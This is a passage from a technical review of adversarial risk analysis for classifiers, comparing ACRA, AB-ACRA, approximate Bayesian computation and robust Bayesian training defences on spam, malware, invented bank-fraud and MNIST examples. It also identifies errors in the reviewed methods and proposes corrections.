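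Training took 132 seconds on average. The attack covered about 3,260 training wines with 11 measurements each, or about 36,000 numbers. Naveiro and Ríos Insua say earlier numerical methods couldn't have handled a problem this large in reasonable time. They considered the forward scheme impractical here, but with the faster calculation it would need only 11 columns, one for each weight.

The problem is also easier than its size suggests. The rival's choices for different wines don't affect each other, and each has an exact solution, in which he divides the predicted score by 1 + c|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The producer could put this formula into her own problem instead of simulating the rival's steps. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026), a paper on adversaries who try to infer private data, similarly argues that full nested optimisation is rarely necessary because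 standard loss functions give explicit best responses. An analyst should look for such a formula before simulating.

Naveiro Flores extends the gradient method to a producer who doesn't know c. The producer draws N values of c from her distribution, calculates the rival's response to each, and maximises her average utility. The gradient is the average of the N separate gradients, which processors can calculate in parallel. This is a Bayesian game, but its solution is the same as the ARA decision because the rival sees her weights before he acts.

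He tested this model against one that assumed the mean value of c and against ridge regression. The model that allowed for uncertainty had the lowest error, and its advantage was largest when c varied most. As in the spam experiment, the defender's assumptions about the attacker were correct by construction.

### Use for classification

Neither of these studies applied its method to ACRA. Naveiro Flores only suggests that APS might combine ACRA's simulation of attacks and its choice of verdict in one stage. An outer chain would save little because there are only two verdicts to compare. An inner chain might help when a spammer has thousands of possible disguises, but ACRA already has a formula for his expected utility from each one, so an ordinary search might do as well. APS seems more useful for choosing a whole classification rule that the attacker will see.

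Gradient methods need continuous decisions, differentiable utilities and a single best response for the attacker. Adding a word to an email isn't a continuous decision, because the spammer either adds it or doesn't. His choice stays the same under small changes to the filter and then switches, so the derivative of his response is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show where the switch happens. Averaging the derivatives over many simulated spammers doesn't help, because each one is zero.

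The bank has the same problem, because the fraudster's response jumps once the bank visibly blocks more than 40% of high payments. The best rule lies just beside this jump, where the fraudster's best response is not unique and the gradient doesn't show that the jump is near. Augmented probability simulation (APS) needs no derivatives, so it could compare rules on both sides of the jump.

In *Augmented probability simulation methods for sequential games*, Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2023) concentrate on two-stage games but say that their framework also applies in principle to games with more stages. *Simulation Based Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses the same technique of simulating H outcomes to choose which point to evaluate next when each evaluation takes a lot of resources. The method needs only samples from the model's predictions, not a formula for their probabilities. Likewise, a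 defender could use APS with an attacker model that she can simulate but cannot write down as a formula.

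## Using other classifiers and more than two classes

ACRA works only with generative classifiers such as naive Bayes, because it needs p_C(x | +) for every x that could have been changed into x'. Logistic regression, random forests and most neural networks are discriminative, so they don't model p_C(x | +).

That rules out many accurate models. On the Spambase emails before any attack, *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* reports accuracies of 94.6% for a random forest, 92.8% for logistic regression and 89.1% for naive Bayes. Gallego and colleagues therefore developed a version that works with any number of classes and any classifier that produces probabilities. Naveiro Flores calls it AB-ACRA.

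### Working back to the original

Imagine a classifier who knows exactly how the attacker altered an instance and can undo the change. She would recover the original x and apply her ordinary classifier to that instead of to x'. In practice she doesn't know x, so AB-ACRA gives her a probability distribution over the possible originals, p_C(x | x'), and averages the ordinary classifier's output over it:

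score(y) = Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(y | x) p_C(x | x')

She treats the scores as class probabilities and chooses the verdict with the highest expected utility. If she can draw N originals from p_C(x | x'), the score for each class is the average of p_C(y | x) over those draws.

The hard part is estimating p_C(x | x'). Naveiro Flores mentions two shortcuts that need no model of the attacker. One treats every instance within a certain distance of x' as an equally likely original, and the other gives nearer instances more weight.

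The first shortcut does little when there are many features. Suppose a program has 76 yes-or-no features and the attacker has changed one of them. There are 76 candidates that differ from x' in one feature, so the true original gets a weight of 1/76. If the ordinary classifier gives the true original a 95% probability of being malicious, and gives x' and the other 75 candidates 10%, the average is 11% and the program still passes.

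### Simulating forwards

AB-ACRA gets a better distribution by simulating the whole process from original to observed instance and keeping the runs that end at x':

1. Draw an instance x from p_C(x), the clean distribution of all instances, malicious and innocent together.
2. Draw its class y from the ordinary classifier's probabilities p_C(y | x).
3. If y is innocent, leave x as it is. If y is malicious, draw one set of utilities and beliefs for the attacker, find his best alteration and apply it.
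4. Keep x if the result is identical to x'. Otherwise discard it and start again.
5. Once N originals have been kept, average p_C(y | x) over them and choose the verdict.

This is rejection sampling. The simulation draws x with probability p_C(x) and turns it into x' with probability p_C(x' | x). By Bayes' rule, the product of these probabilities is proportional to p_C(x | x'), so the kept originals follow that distribution.

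In the earlier payment example, 10,000 draws would include about 630 high payments. About 140 of these would be fraudulent, and the simulated fraudsters would change 93 of the fraudulent ones to medium. Another 1,510 payments would start and stay medium. A bank that observes a medium payment would keep these 1,603 draws, 5.8% of which began as high payments.

AB-ACRA simulates at most one attacker per draw because it only needs examples of attacks. ACRA has to estimate the probability of each attack, so it simulates 1,000 attackers for every possible original. AB-ACRA also never has to list the originating set.

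However, AB-ACRA still requires some modelling of the features, because step 1 needs a way to draw realistic instances. Naveiro Flores suggests using a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, or an energy-based model. A simpler option is to pick instances at random from the clean training data.

With several classes, the attacker's decision needs a small change. His expected utility from an altered version z of a malicious instance is

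Σ_c u_A(c, y) p_A(c | z)

where the sum runs over the innocent classes, u_A(c, y) is his gain when she takes an instance of class y for class c, and p_A(c | z) is his probability that she will do so. He gains nothing if she puts the instance in the wrong malicious class. This may be unrealistic for malware. If a company isolates a computer infected with a trojan but only displays a warning about adware, the maker of a trojan gains from having it taken for adware. Adding the malicious classes to the sum, with smaller gains, would allow for this.

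The classifier draws the fraudster's probabilities from beta distributions centred on her own estimates. If there are several innocent classes, separate beta draws can add up to more than 1, so a Dirichlet distribution would be safer.

The printed procedure also uses confusing notation for the attacker's options. As written, the simulated attacker chooses from the set that elsewhere means the possible originals of the observed x', but he should choose from the feasible alterations of the x he started with. A program that followed the notation literally would let him turn any malicious instance, however different from x', into something close to x'.

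### Accepting near matches

Requiring an exact match works for payments with three possible amounts. But 76 yes-or-no features allow 2^76, or about 8 × 10^22, possible programs, so the simulation might never produce the one the classifier observed.

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) was developed for models that are easy to simulate but whose probabilities are hard to calculate. According to Pesonen (2023), it has grown over two decades from an initial idea into a practical tool. It accepts a simulated result x̃' that is close enough to the observed one:

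distance between s(x̃') and s(x') < tolerance

Here s stands for summary statistics, a few numbers that should capture the relevant information in an instance. AB-ACRA's experiments use a selection of the most influential features as s, so the natural distance is the number of these features on which the two instances differ.

The table shows how much this helps with 12 selected features, assuming each appears in half of all programs independently of the others. Real features are less evenly spread, so typical programs would have matches more often.

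| Differences allowed among the 12 features | Share of draws accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 1 | 1 in 315 |
| 2 | 1 in 52 |
| 4 | 19% |
| 7 | 81% |

With a loose tolerance, sampling is fast, but the sampler accepts originals that are barely related to x'. If seven differences were allowed, it would keep most of its draws, and each class's score would be close to that class's overall share.

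The rule in the text accepts a draw only if its distance is below the tolerance, but the printed algorithm also accepts one whose distance equals the tolerance. Anyone reproducing the experiments would need to check which rule the code uses. When the distance is a whole number, a tolerance of 1 requires an exact match on the selected features under the first rule but allows one difference under the second. In the table, the choice of rule changes the number of draws needed by a factor of 13.

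The choice of summary statistics matters even more, because x' affects the classification only through them. Two programs with the same values for the 12 selected features get the same score, apart from sampling error, even if they differ in all the other 64.

*Approximate Bayesian Computation via Classification* (Wang, Kaji and Rockova, 2022) avoids summary statistics by comparing the whole distributions of the real and simulated data. This approach suits a data set with many observations, but AB-ACRA has to handle one x' at a time.

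### The malware experiment

Gallego and colleagues tested the method on the malware data described earlier, which has 76 features and four classes. The malicious half of the programs comes from the scanning service VirusTotal, and the harmless half comes from clean copies of the Program Files folder in Windows 7 and 8.

The ordinary classifier is a multinomial regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes. The researchers trained it on 80% of the programs, let a simulated attacker change at most one feature of each malicious program in the remaining 20%, and repeated this ten times. AB-ACRA used the 12 features with the largest coefficients as summary statistics and a tolerance of 1.

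| Classifier | Programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial regression | Unaltered | 68% |
| Multinomial regression | Attacked | 52% |
| Uniform guess over originals one change away | Attacked | 52% |
| AB-ACRA | Attacked | 66% |

AB-ACRA recovers 14 of the 16 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack. The attack had left the regression barely more accurate than labelling every program harmless, which would be right half the time. But the experiment uses the 0-1 utility, so mistaking a trojan for a virus counts as much as letting it through. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how much malware each classifier would have stopped.

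With a tolerance of 2, AB-ACRA beat the unprotected regression after accepting just five originals for each program, and its accuracy soon levelled off as that number rose towards 100. Reducing the tolerance from 7 to 1 made the method more accurate but slower.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the uniform guess. The simulated attacker estimates his chance of success by averaging the regression's probabilities over 40 random programs that differ from his altered version in one feature. The uniform guess classifies programs by the same average, apart from sampling error. So the attacker is optimising against that defence, while no attacker in the experiment optimises against AB-ACRA. Still, the uniform guess would probably do badly against other attackers too, because it gives so little weight to the true original.

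As in the spam experiment with ACRA, the defender's distributions are centred on the attacker's actual utilities and beliefs. Another difficulty is that AB-ACRA ignores any change outside its 12 features. Comparing it with an ordinary regression trained only on those features would show how much of the improvement comes from modelling the attacker and how much from ignoring the other 64.

### Four spam filters

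*Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* applies the same method to Spambase with four classifiers. The spammer can add or remove up to two words. The filter uses the 11 most influential words as summary statistics, a tolerance of 1, and 20 accepted originals per message.

| Classifier | Clean mail | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with the ABC method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 92.4% |
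| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 82.0% |

The defence improves all four classifiers. Logistic regression recovers nearly all of its lost accuracy, while the neural network recovers only a third. The random forest is the most accurate filter on clean mail but the least accurate under attack, and even with the defence it remains ten percentage points behind naive Bayes. A mail provider that adopted AB-ACRA to use a more accurate classifier could therefore end up with a less accurate filter than naive Bayes with the same defence.

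*Perspectives* doesn't explain these differences. A small set of words may be a poor summary for a random forest or neural network, which can rely on combinations of many words. Naive Bayes may benefit from ignoring 43 of the 54 words, because it treats related words as independent evidence and so counts some evidence more than once. This could partly explain why it does better here than on clean mail, an improvement that *Perspectives* attributes to a regularising effect.

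### What an alteration reveals

The averaging rule contains a mistake that these experiments don't expose. It uses p_C(y | x), the probability of class y for an instance that starts out as x. But the classifier also knows that the instance ended up as x'. The exact formula is

p_C(y | X' = x') = Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(y | x, x') p_C(x | x')

The two rules agree only if x' gives no further information about the class once x is known. In an integrity attack, x' can give further information. If it differs from x, the instance must be malicious, so p_C(+ | x, x') is 1.

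The thought experiment behind the method has the same problem. A classifier who knew that the attacker had altered an instance would already know it was malicious. At most, she would need to recover the original to decide which malicious class it belonged to.

The payment example shows what can go wrong. A medium payment has a 5.8% chance of having started out high. The averaging rule gives that possibility the ordinary fraud probability of a high payment, 0.222, because most high payments are honest. But honest customers don't disguise their payments, so the correct value is 1:

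averaging: 0.058 × 0.222 + 0.942 × 0.026 = 0.038

exact: 0.058 × 1 + 0.942 × 0.026 = 0.083

The bank's threshold is 0.048, so it accepts medium payments under the averaging rule and blocks them under the exact one.

The rule also overestimates the probability of fraud for payments that the fraudster left unchanged. A payment that arrives high must have been high originally, so averaging gives 0.222. The correct probability is 0.087, because the fraudster has changed two thirds of the fraudulent high payments and they no longer arrive high.

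| Forecast | Observed payment | Averaging | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| He attacks with probability 2/3 | High | 0.222 | 0.087 |
| | Medium | 0.038 | 0.083 |
| He always attacks | High | 0.222 | 0 |
| | Medium | 0.043 | 0.109 |

The averaging rule gives the correct total of 200 frauds per 10,000 payments, but with the first forecast it counts about 73 medium frauds as high ones. Its result for medium payments stays below 0.048 even if the attack is certain, so no forecast can change the bank's decision. The bank blocks only high payments, as it would if it ignored the fraudster. If he attacks two thirds of the time, this costs the bank 0.356 per payment instead of 0.236.

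*Perspectives* uses the exact formula in its generative version and the average in its discriminative version, so a bank that could apply either would get different answers for the same payment.

The mistake does less harm when the attacker mostly disguises instances that the ordinary classifier would almost certainly have caught. If a message had a 99% probability of being spam before it was altered, replacing 0.99 with 1 makes no practical difference. This may be why the method works well on spam with some classifiers. Payments are harder because even among suspicious payments, most are legitimate. The malware regression's predictions are also often uncertain, since about a third of them are wrong on unaltered programs. The exact rule might therefore improve on AB-ACRA's 66%.

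Averaging would be correct if the attacker altered instances regardless of their class. Someone who tampers with images of handwritten digits might do this, because no one could then tell from an altered image which digit it shows.

### Keeping the sampled class

The repair is simple because AB-ACRA already draws a class in step 2. In the 2020 versions, the sampler uses that class to decide whether to simulate an attack, then returns only x. If it returns y as well, the classifier can estimate the probability of each class directly:

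p̂_C(y | X' = x') = (accepted draws with class y) / (all accepted draws)

The simulation produces each combination of x, y and x' with its joint probability, p_C(x) p_C(y | x) p_C(x' | x, y). The share of each class among the draws that end at x' therefore estimates the probability of that class given x'. For a medium payment, about 133 of the 1,603 accepted draws are fraudulent, so the estimated probability of fraud is 0.083.

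This works for any number of classes. It also works with near matches, because it uses the sampled class to tell malicious instances from innocent ones. Counting every accepted x that differs from x' as malicious would wrongly include innocent instances that differ from x' only within the tolerance.

The 2024 article by Gallego and colleagues still describes sampling the originals as a key step and proposes using ABC during operations. An analyst working from any version should check that the sampler keeps the class and that the final rule uses that class.

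Keeping the class makes the estimate noisier, because each accepted draw now contributes a 0 or a 1 instead of a probability. Five or 20 draws may be enough when one class is much more likely than the others, but the bank would need about 240 accepted draws to separate 0.083 from the threshold of 0.048 by two standard errors.

If the possible originals are few enough to list, the classifier can avoid this noise. With two classes, Bayes' rule allows her to write ACRA's odds of "malicious" using the ordinary classifier and the overall frequency of each instance:

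odds = Σ_{x in O(x')} p_C(x → x' | x, +) p_C(+ | x) p_C(x) / [p_C(− | x') p_C(x')]

For a medium payment, the numerator is 133 frauds per 10,000 payments and the denominator is 1,470 honest payments, which again gives a probability of 0.083. The formula doesn't require a separate feature distribution for each class, but it does require the frequency of each original relative to x', which a discriminative classifier can't provide by itself.

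For larger problems, the classifier can reduce the computation spent on sampling by reusing her simulations. Steps 1 to 3 don't depend on the observed x', so she can run them once, store a large collection of altered and unaltered instances with their classes, and search it for matches whenever a new instance arrives. She could also train a new classifier on that collection, so she wouldn't have to search for matches as instances arrive.

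## Moving the attacker model into training

ACRA and AB-ACRA do most of their computation after an instance arrives, when the classifier has to infer which originals could have produced x'. This is infeasible for images. An image in MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows about 10^1888 different images. The classifier can't list the possible originals of a digit, and a simulation that attacked random digits would almost never reproduce the one she received.

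Reasoning forwards from an original instance to its attacked version is much easier than reasoning backwards. The training set already contains originals with known classes, so a model of the attack can be applied to each one to simulate what the attacker would send. Gallego and colleagues therefore offer a second method for large problems, which samples from p(x' | x) during training and doesn't need p(x | x') when an instance arrives. It requires a classifier whose probabilities change smoothly with its weights, such as logistic regression or a neural network, which rules out random forests.

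### Attacks that follow the gradient

Unlike a word in an email, a pixel can change by a tiny amount. An attacker who knows a network's weights can calculate how its output responds to each pixel, and then move every pixel in the more harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x' = x − ε sign ∇_x log p(y | x, β)

Here β stands for the weights, y is the true class and ε is the change to each pixel.

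Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model adds up weighted pixels, as logistic regression does, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1, in whichever direction lowers the log-odds, lowers them by 7.8 in total, which turns a 99% probability into 4%. Rios Insua and colleagues trained a simple network that classified 99% of MNIST digits correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 62%, although the altered digit they show still looks like a 2 to a person.

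Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image too far from the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to protect the model. Madry and co-authors gave it its standard form in 2018:

minimise over β the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ, y; β)

For each training example, the program looks for the most damaging change δ within the distance limit. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example, and repeats. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* notes that this worst-case defence amounts to a zero-sum game. Fraud is rarely zero-sum, since blocking an honest payment harms the bank without benefiting the fraudster.

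### Random attacks on uncertain models

The 2020 method replaces the single worst attack with a random one. Starting from a training example, the program repeats the step

x_{t+1} = x_t − ε sign ∇_x log p(y | x_t, β) + N(0, 2ε)

where the last term is random noise with variance 2ε. The program can draw the step size ε from a rescaled beta distribution and the number of steps from a Poisson distribution. It can also choose at random between different kinds of attack. These draws express the classifier's uncertainty about how strong and how persistent the attacker will be.

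He is also unlikely to know her exact weights, so the simulated attacks shouldn't all target the same network. The program therefore samples many plausible sets of weights. It does this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to ordinary gradient training:

β_{t+1} = β_t + η ∇_β [log p(y | x, β) + log p(β)] + N(0, 2η)

Half of the instances x are clean and half are attacked. Training thus favours weights that classify both kinds correctly and that are plausible under the prior p(β), while the noise keeps the weights moving. To classify a new instance, the program averages the predictions of several sampled networks.

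Both formulas need care when implemented. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the noise in the first formula has a standard deviation of 0.45, more than four times the size of the step, so a program that followed the formula literally would mostly add speckle. In the second formula, the gradient from one instance should be multiplied by the size of the training set. Otherwise, the sampled weights vary as much as if the classifier had been trained on only one instance.

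The thesis tested the method on Spambase with logistic regression and a neural network. Their accuracies were 93.1% and 93.7% on clean mail, and 94.6% and 96.0% on attacked mail after robust training. The neural network had reached only 81.1% with AB-ACRA. The comparison is rough because the networks in the two experiments were trained differently, but robust training seems to work much better for a neural network than matching on 11 words.

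The researchers trained a two-layer network on 50,000 MNIST digits and tested it on 10,000. The strongest FGSM attack cut the undefended network's accuracy from 99% to around 50%. The new method was more accurate than adversarial training under both FGSM and PGD, and the difference grew as the attacks became stronger.

These digit results are now mainly of historical interest, because later tests showed that a defence can easily look better than it is. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when more than 50 defended models were re-tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the accuracy under attack claimed for most of them proved over 10 percentage points too high. Randomised defences need especially careful testing, since noise can distort the gradient that an attacker follows without removing the weakness. Larger images are also harder to protect. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that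 robust models for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classify 27–64% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 82–94% without an attack.

### Can forward sampling replace backward sampling?

Gallego and colleagues try to connect robust training with AB-ACRA, which averages over p(x | x'), the distribution of the original instance x given the attacked instance x'. They argue that if x and x' have similar densities, p(x | x') is close to p(x' | x), so one can sample attacks instead of originals. A training objective can encourage similar densities by penalising the difference between them, while also rewarding plausible weights and correct answers on clean and attacked instances.

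The argument doesn't work. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | x') = p(x' | x) p(x) / p_obs(x'), where p_obs(x') = Σ_x p(x' | x) p(x)

The denominator is the probability that x' arrives after the attacker has acted. In the argument, the clean density at x' replaces this probability, but it is a different quantity.

Suppose eleven kinds of message are equally common, so they have the same clean density, and a spammer turns the first ten into the eleventh. A message of the first kind becomes the eleventh kind with probability 1, but the probability that an observed message of the eleventh kind began as the first is 1/11.

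In the digit experiment, the energy differences range from 0.070 to 2.204, where energy is the negative logarithm of a density, up to a constant. A difference of 0.070 means that one density is about 7% higher than the other. The difference doesn't show how many other originals lead to the same x'.

The classifier doesn't need the claim. If she applies the right attack to the right instances and keeps their true classes, a flexible enough model directly learns p(y | X' = x'), which her decision rule requires. Training this way also avoids AB-ACRA's averaging mistake.

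She does need the right proportion of attacked instances. Mixing equal numbers of clean and attacked examples halves the attack rate. In the bank example, this turns the forecast of 2/3 into 1/3, which doesn't change the best rule. But a forecast of 0.4 would become 0.2, and the bank would accept medium payments that it should block.

### The attack as a random channel

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes defence in training and defence in operation with one framework. It represents the attack as a random channel, p(x' | x, θ), which gives the probability of each altered version of x when the defender's model has parameters θ. The channel may be Gaussian noise, a known attack with random settings, a mixture of attacks, or a second neural network that learns to make damaging changes. The framework covers regression as well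 as classification, and the defender keeps a distribution over θ.

In the reactive defence, she trains on clean data and works backwards when x' arrives. She uses her N training instances as candidate originals and S sampled sets of parameters:

p(y | x') ≈ (1/S) Σ_s Σ_i w_si p(y | x_i, θ_s)

w_si = p(x' | x_i, θ_s) / Σ_k p(x' | x_k, θ_s)

AB-ACRA keeps or discards each candidate, whereas this formula weights it by how likely the channel is to turn it into x'.

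This is the offline version, in which every θ_s counts equally. The online version gives more weight to parameters that make x' more likely. Suppose one set of parameters gives a fraud probability of 0.2 and another gives 0.8, and the first makes x' nine times as likely as the second. The offline version averages the two probabilities equally and gives 0.5, while the online version weights them 9 to 1 and gives 0.26.

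In both versions, x' affects the answer only through the weights. The network classifies the stored training instances, not the new one, so the defence works much like a nearest-neighbour method. The defence also makes the same averaging mistake as AB-ACRA, which matters more when classifying payments than when classifying digits.

The proactive defence runs the channel during training and treats each label as if it came from the altered instance. The likelihood of a label is then an average over attacks:

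p(y_i | x_i, θ) = E_{x'}[p(y_i | x', θ)]

The exact distribution over θ is too hard to compute, so Arce and colleagues use variational inference. They choose a simpler distribution q(θ) and adjust it to maximise

E_q[Σ_i log E_{x'} p(y_i | x', θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where KL measures how far q is from the prior. The logarithm of an average is awkward to estimate from samples. Jensen's inequality allows them to move the logarithm inside and maximise a lower bound instead:

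E_q[Σ_i E_{x'} log p(y_i | x', θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The program can now draw parameters, attack a batch of training instances and take a gradient step.

The bound is arguably a better objective than the original expression, though the paper presents it as a computational convenience. Suppose two attacks are equally likely, and a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The original expression gives a score of log 0.5 = −0.69, while the bound gives −1.20 and so penalises the failure more heavily.

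In the payment example, fitting the bound also gives the correct fraud probabilities if the channel turns two thirds of the fraudulent high payments into medium ones and we ignore the prior. These probabilities are 0.087 for high payments and 0.083 for medium ones, while fitting the original likelihood gives 0.100 and 0.079.

An analyst applying the framework to fraud should also change the channel, which depends on x and θ but not on the class, even though the attacks in the experiments use the true label to set the direction of the change. Leaving out the class hardly matters for digits, because the image nearly always determines the label. For payments, the channel should be p(x' | x, y, θ), so that honest payments can stay unchanged.

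The two defences generally give different predictions, even when they use the same channel. Arce and colleagues prove this with a linear model in which x has mean zero and y is θx plus noise. When x' is 0, the only uncertainty in the proactive prediction is the noise in y. The reactive prediction is less certain because the original x may not have been 0.

### Two known defences as limiting cases

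Adversarial training is a special case of the proactive defence in which the channel always produces the worst attack within the distance limit, the defender replaces her distribution over θ with its most probable value, and the prior is flat. Like Dalvi's filter, it assumes that the defender is certain about the attack, although the two assume different attackers.

The reactive defence leads to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an instance and chooses the most frequent answer. The defender again uses a single θ and assumes that every original is equally likely beforehand and that the attack is Gaussian noise. The possible originals then have a Gaussian distribution centred on x'. In this special case p(x | x') and p(x' | x) are equal, because the noise is symmetric and the clean density is flat.

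The match with smoothing isn't quite exact, since the Bayesian version averages probabilities while smoothing counts votes. If two noisy copies give "7" a probability of 0.55 and "1" a probability of 0.45, and a third gives "7" 0.05 and "1" 0.95, the vote favours "7" but the average favours "1".

### Results on digits

The main experiment uses MNIST and attacks of size 2, so the squared changes to all pixels add up to at most 4. An attack spread evenly would change each pixel by about 0.07. PGD takes 50 steps. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit. Lower is better, and giving every digit a probability of 10% would score 2.30.

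| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Log loss, clean | Log loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step attacks, half clean | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture channel | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned channel, half clean | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Offline reactive | 0.87 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |
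| Online reactive | 0.89 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The mixture channel does not reduce accuracy on clean digits, and it raises accuracy under PGD from 6% to 70%. The main text lists PGD as part of the mixture, but the supplement describes a simpler mixture of 40% Gaussian noise and 60% one-step attacks of size 1, with three different aims. If the supplement is right, the model reached 70% against attacks that were stronger in kind and twice as large as those it was trained on.

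Clean examples also matter in training. Accuracy on clean data fell to 84% after training only on noisy one-step attacks and to 59% after training only on the learned channel.

The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing. The baseline was trained on equal numbers of clean and one-step attacked images, whereas the standard method uses multi-step PGD attacks. Even though the baseline had trained on one-step attacks, it was only 44% accurate against those of size 2. The model in the third row of the table was trained in almost the same way but with added noise, and Arce and colleagues attribute its much better result to the random channel. Noise may well help, but comparing against a model trained on multi-step PGD attacks would be a fairer test of how much it helps.

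The reactive defences are the most accurate under PGD, but their probabilities are poor. Even on clean digits, the online version has a worse log loss than the 2.30 that comes from giving every digit a 10% probability. It classifies 89% of those digits correctly, so it must assign very high probabilities to some wrong answers. The mixture model's log loss also exceeds 2.30 under attack. A bank that blocks payments above a fraud probability of 0.048 needs reliable probabilities, so accuracy alone would be a bad reason to choose either defence.

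An attack on the underlying network may not work well against a defence that averages over stored digits. The description of the experiment doesn't establish whether PGD allowed for that averaging.

### Results on regression

Arce and colleagues also tested the defences on three regression problems: wine quality, the energy efficiency of buildings and Californian house prices. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that weights large errors more heavily, before and after a PGD attack of size 2.

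| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD | Housing, clean | Housing, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Mixture channel | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Learned channel, half clean | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Online reactive | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

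On wine and energy, the random channels prevent most of the damage. On housing, the attack damages the undefended model much less, and the mixture channel slightly increases the error under PGD. The mixture does reduce the error, from 0.76 to 0.63, under a stronger attack that combines PGD with an attempt to change the model's uncertainty. A defender should therefore check that her model is vulnerable before she accepts a loss of clean accuracy.

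### Defending in training or in operation

The proactive defence makes predictions far faster than the reactive one. On MNIST, the mixture channel raised the training time per batch from 2.48 to 4.69 milliseconds and added nothing to the time per prediction. The online reactive defence took 2,470 milliseconds per digit, compared with 1.60 for an ordinary prediction, even though it used only 100 training images and five sets of parameters.

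For the regression problems, which have few features, the reactive defence took about 3.4 milliseconds instead of 0.6. That would be fast enough for a bank to use on each payment if its data were equally simple. The bank could then change its model of the fraudster without retraining the classifier, which would help when a new kind of attack appears. But it would need to store training payments where the live system could reach them, and correct the averaging mistake.

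A mail provider or an image service will usually prefer the proactive defence, because it handles many features and large volumes. But the forecast becomes part of the trained model, so the provider has to retrain it if attackers change their behaviour.

### What a generic attacker leaves out

Most of these channels describe what an attack does to the features. They are easy to apply to a new problem because they leave out what the attacker gains, what he pays and what he believes about the classifier, but ARA was designed to use that information.

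Suppose the bank trains on a generic channel that leaves half of all payments unchanged and moves the rest to a neighbouring amount, with medium payments equally likely to go up or down. Because the channel also moves honest payments, thousands of honest low payments become medium. Of the 5,000 payments that are then medium, 100 are fraudulent, a probability of 0.02, so the bank accepts medium payments and blocks only high ones, as it would if it ignored the fraudster.

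Distance is also a poor way to limit attacks on payments. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraudster who changes the amount of a payment or the phone used to send it. Nobody can say whether switching from Android to an iPhone is a smaller change than adding a dollar, and the fraudster cares about the cost of a change rather than its size.

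Kireev and colleagues limit the attack by its cost, or by its gain minus its cost. An attacker who only wants to avoid a loss will spend up to $2,000 to get a $2,000 payment through, but no more than $200 on a $200 payment. A defence that assumes the same budget for both can leave the larger payment exposed. In tests on three datasets, they found that treating every example as equally important could make a model less robust against attackers who value some attacks more than others. Training against those attackers protected the model from them and from attackers who value all attacks equally.

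Their defender needs only a lower limit on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attacks at that limit also withstands the same attacks when they cost more. This limit is easier to provide than the probability distributions ARA requires, but using it keeps some of the pessimism of a worst-case defence.

A bank with better information could use the full ARA attacker as its channel. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* mentions this option but does not test it on images. The program would alter the fraudulent payments in the training data with the same simulation of the fraudster that AB-ACRA uses. Since fraud is rare, there would be few attacks to simulate in each pass through the data. But if the fraudster's beliefs are centred on the classifier's probabilities, as in ACRA, they change as the classifier is trained, so the program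 would have to simulate the attacks again during training.

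## Testing what happens when the attacker model is wrong

Most of the experiments described so far gave the defender a good forecast of the attacker's behaviour. A bank or mail provider also needs to know how much it would lose if its forecast were bad.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The analyst can keep the classifier fixed and test it against attackers who each differ from her attacker model in one respect. She varies what the attacker believes, what he gains or loses, what an attack costs him and which attacks he can carry out. One of the test attackers should do nothing, since a defence can do harm even when nobody attacks. Arce and colleagues stress that the attacks used for testing should be separate from the attacker model built into the defence.

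The table applies this to the invented bank, which expects the fraudster to turn two thirds of his high payments into medium ones and so blocks both amounts. The last column compares the bank's cost per payment with the cost under the best fixed rule against the same behaviour.

| How the real fraudster differs from the model | High frauds he makes medium | False negative rate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
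| He doesn't | 67% | 10% | 0 |
| He thinks the bank blocks 30% of medium payments, not 10% | 33% | 10% | 0 |
| A successful fraud is worth 20 to him, not 10 | 87% | 10% | 0.012 |
| Changing the amount costs him half as much | 92% | 10% | 0.026 |
| He knows the bank's rule | 0% | 10% | 0.067 |
| He can also make payments low, at twice the cost | 67% | 10% | 0 |
| He knows the rule and can make payments low | 0% (all become low) | 80% | 0.116 |

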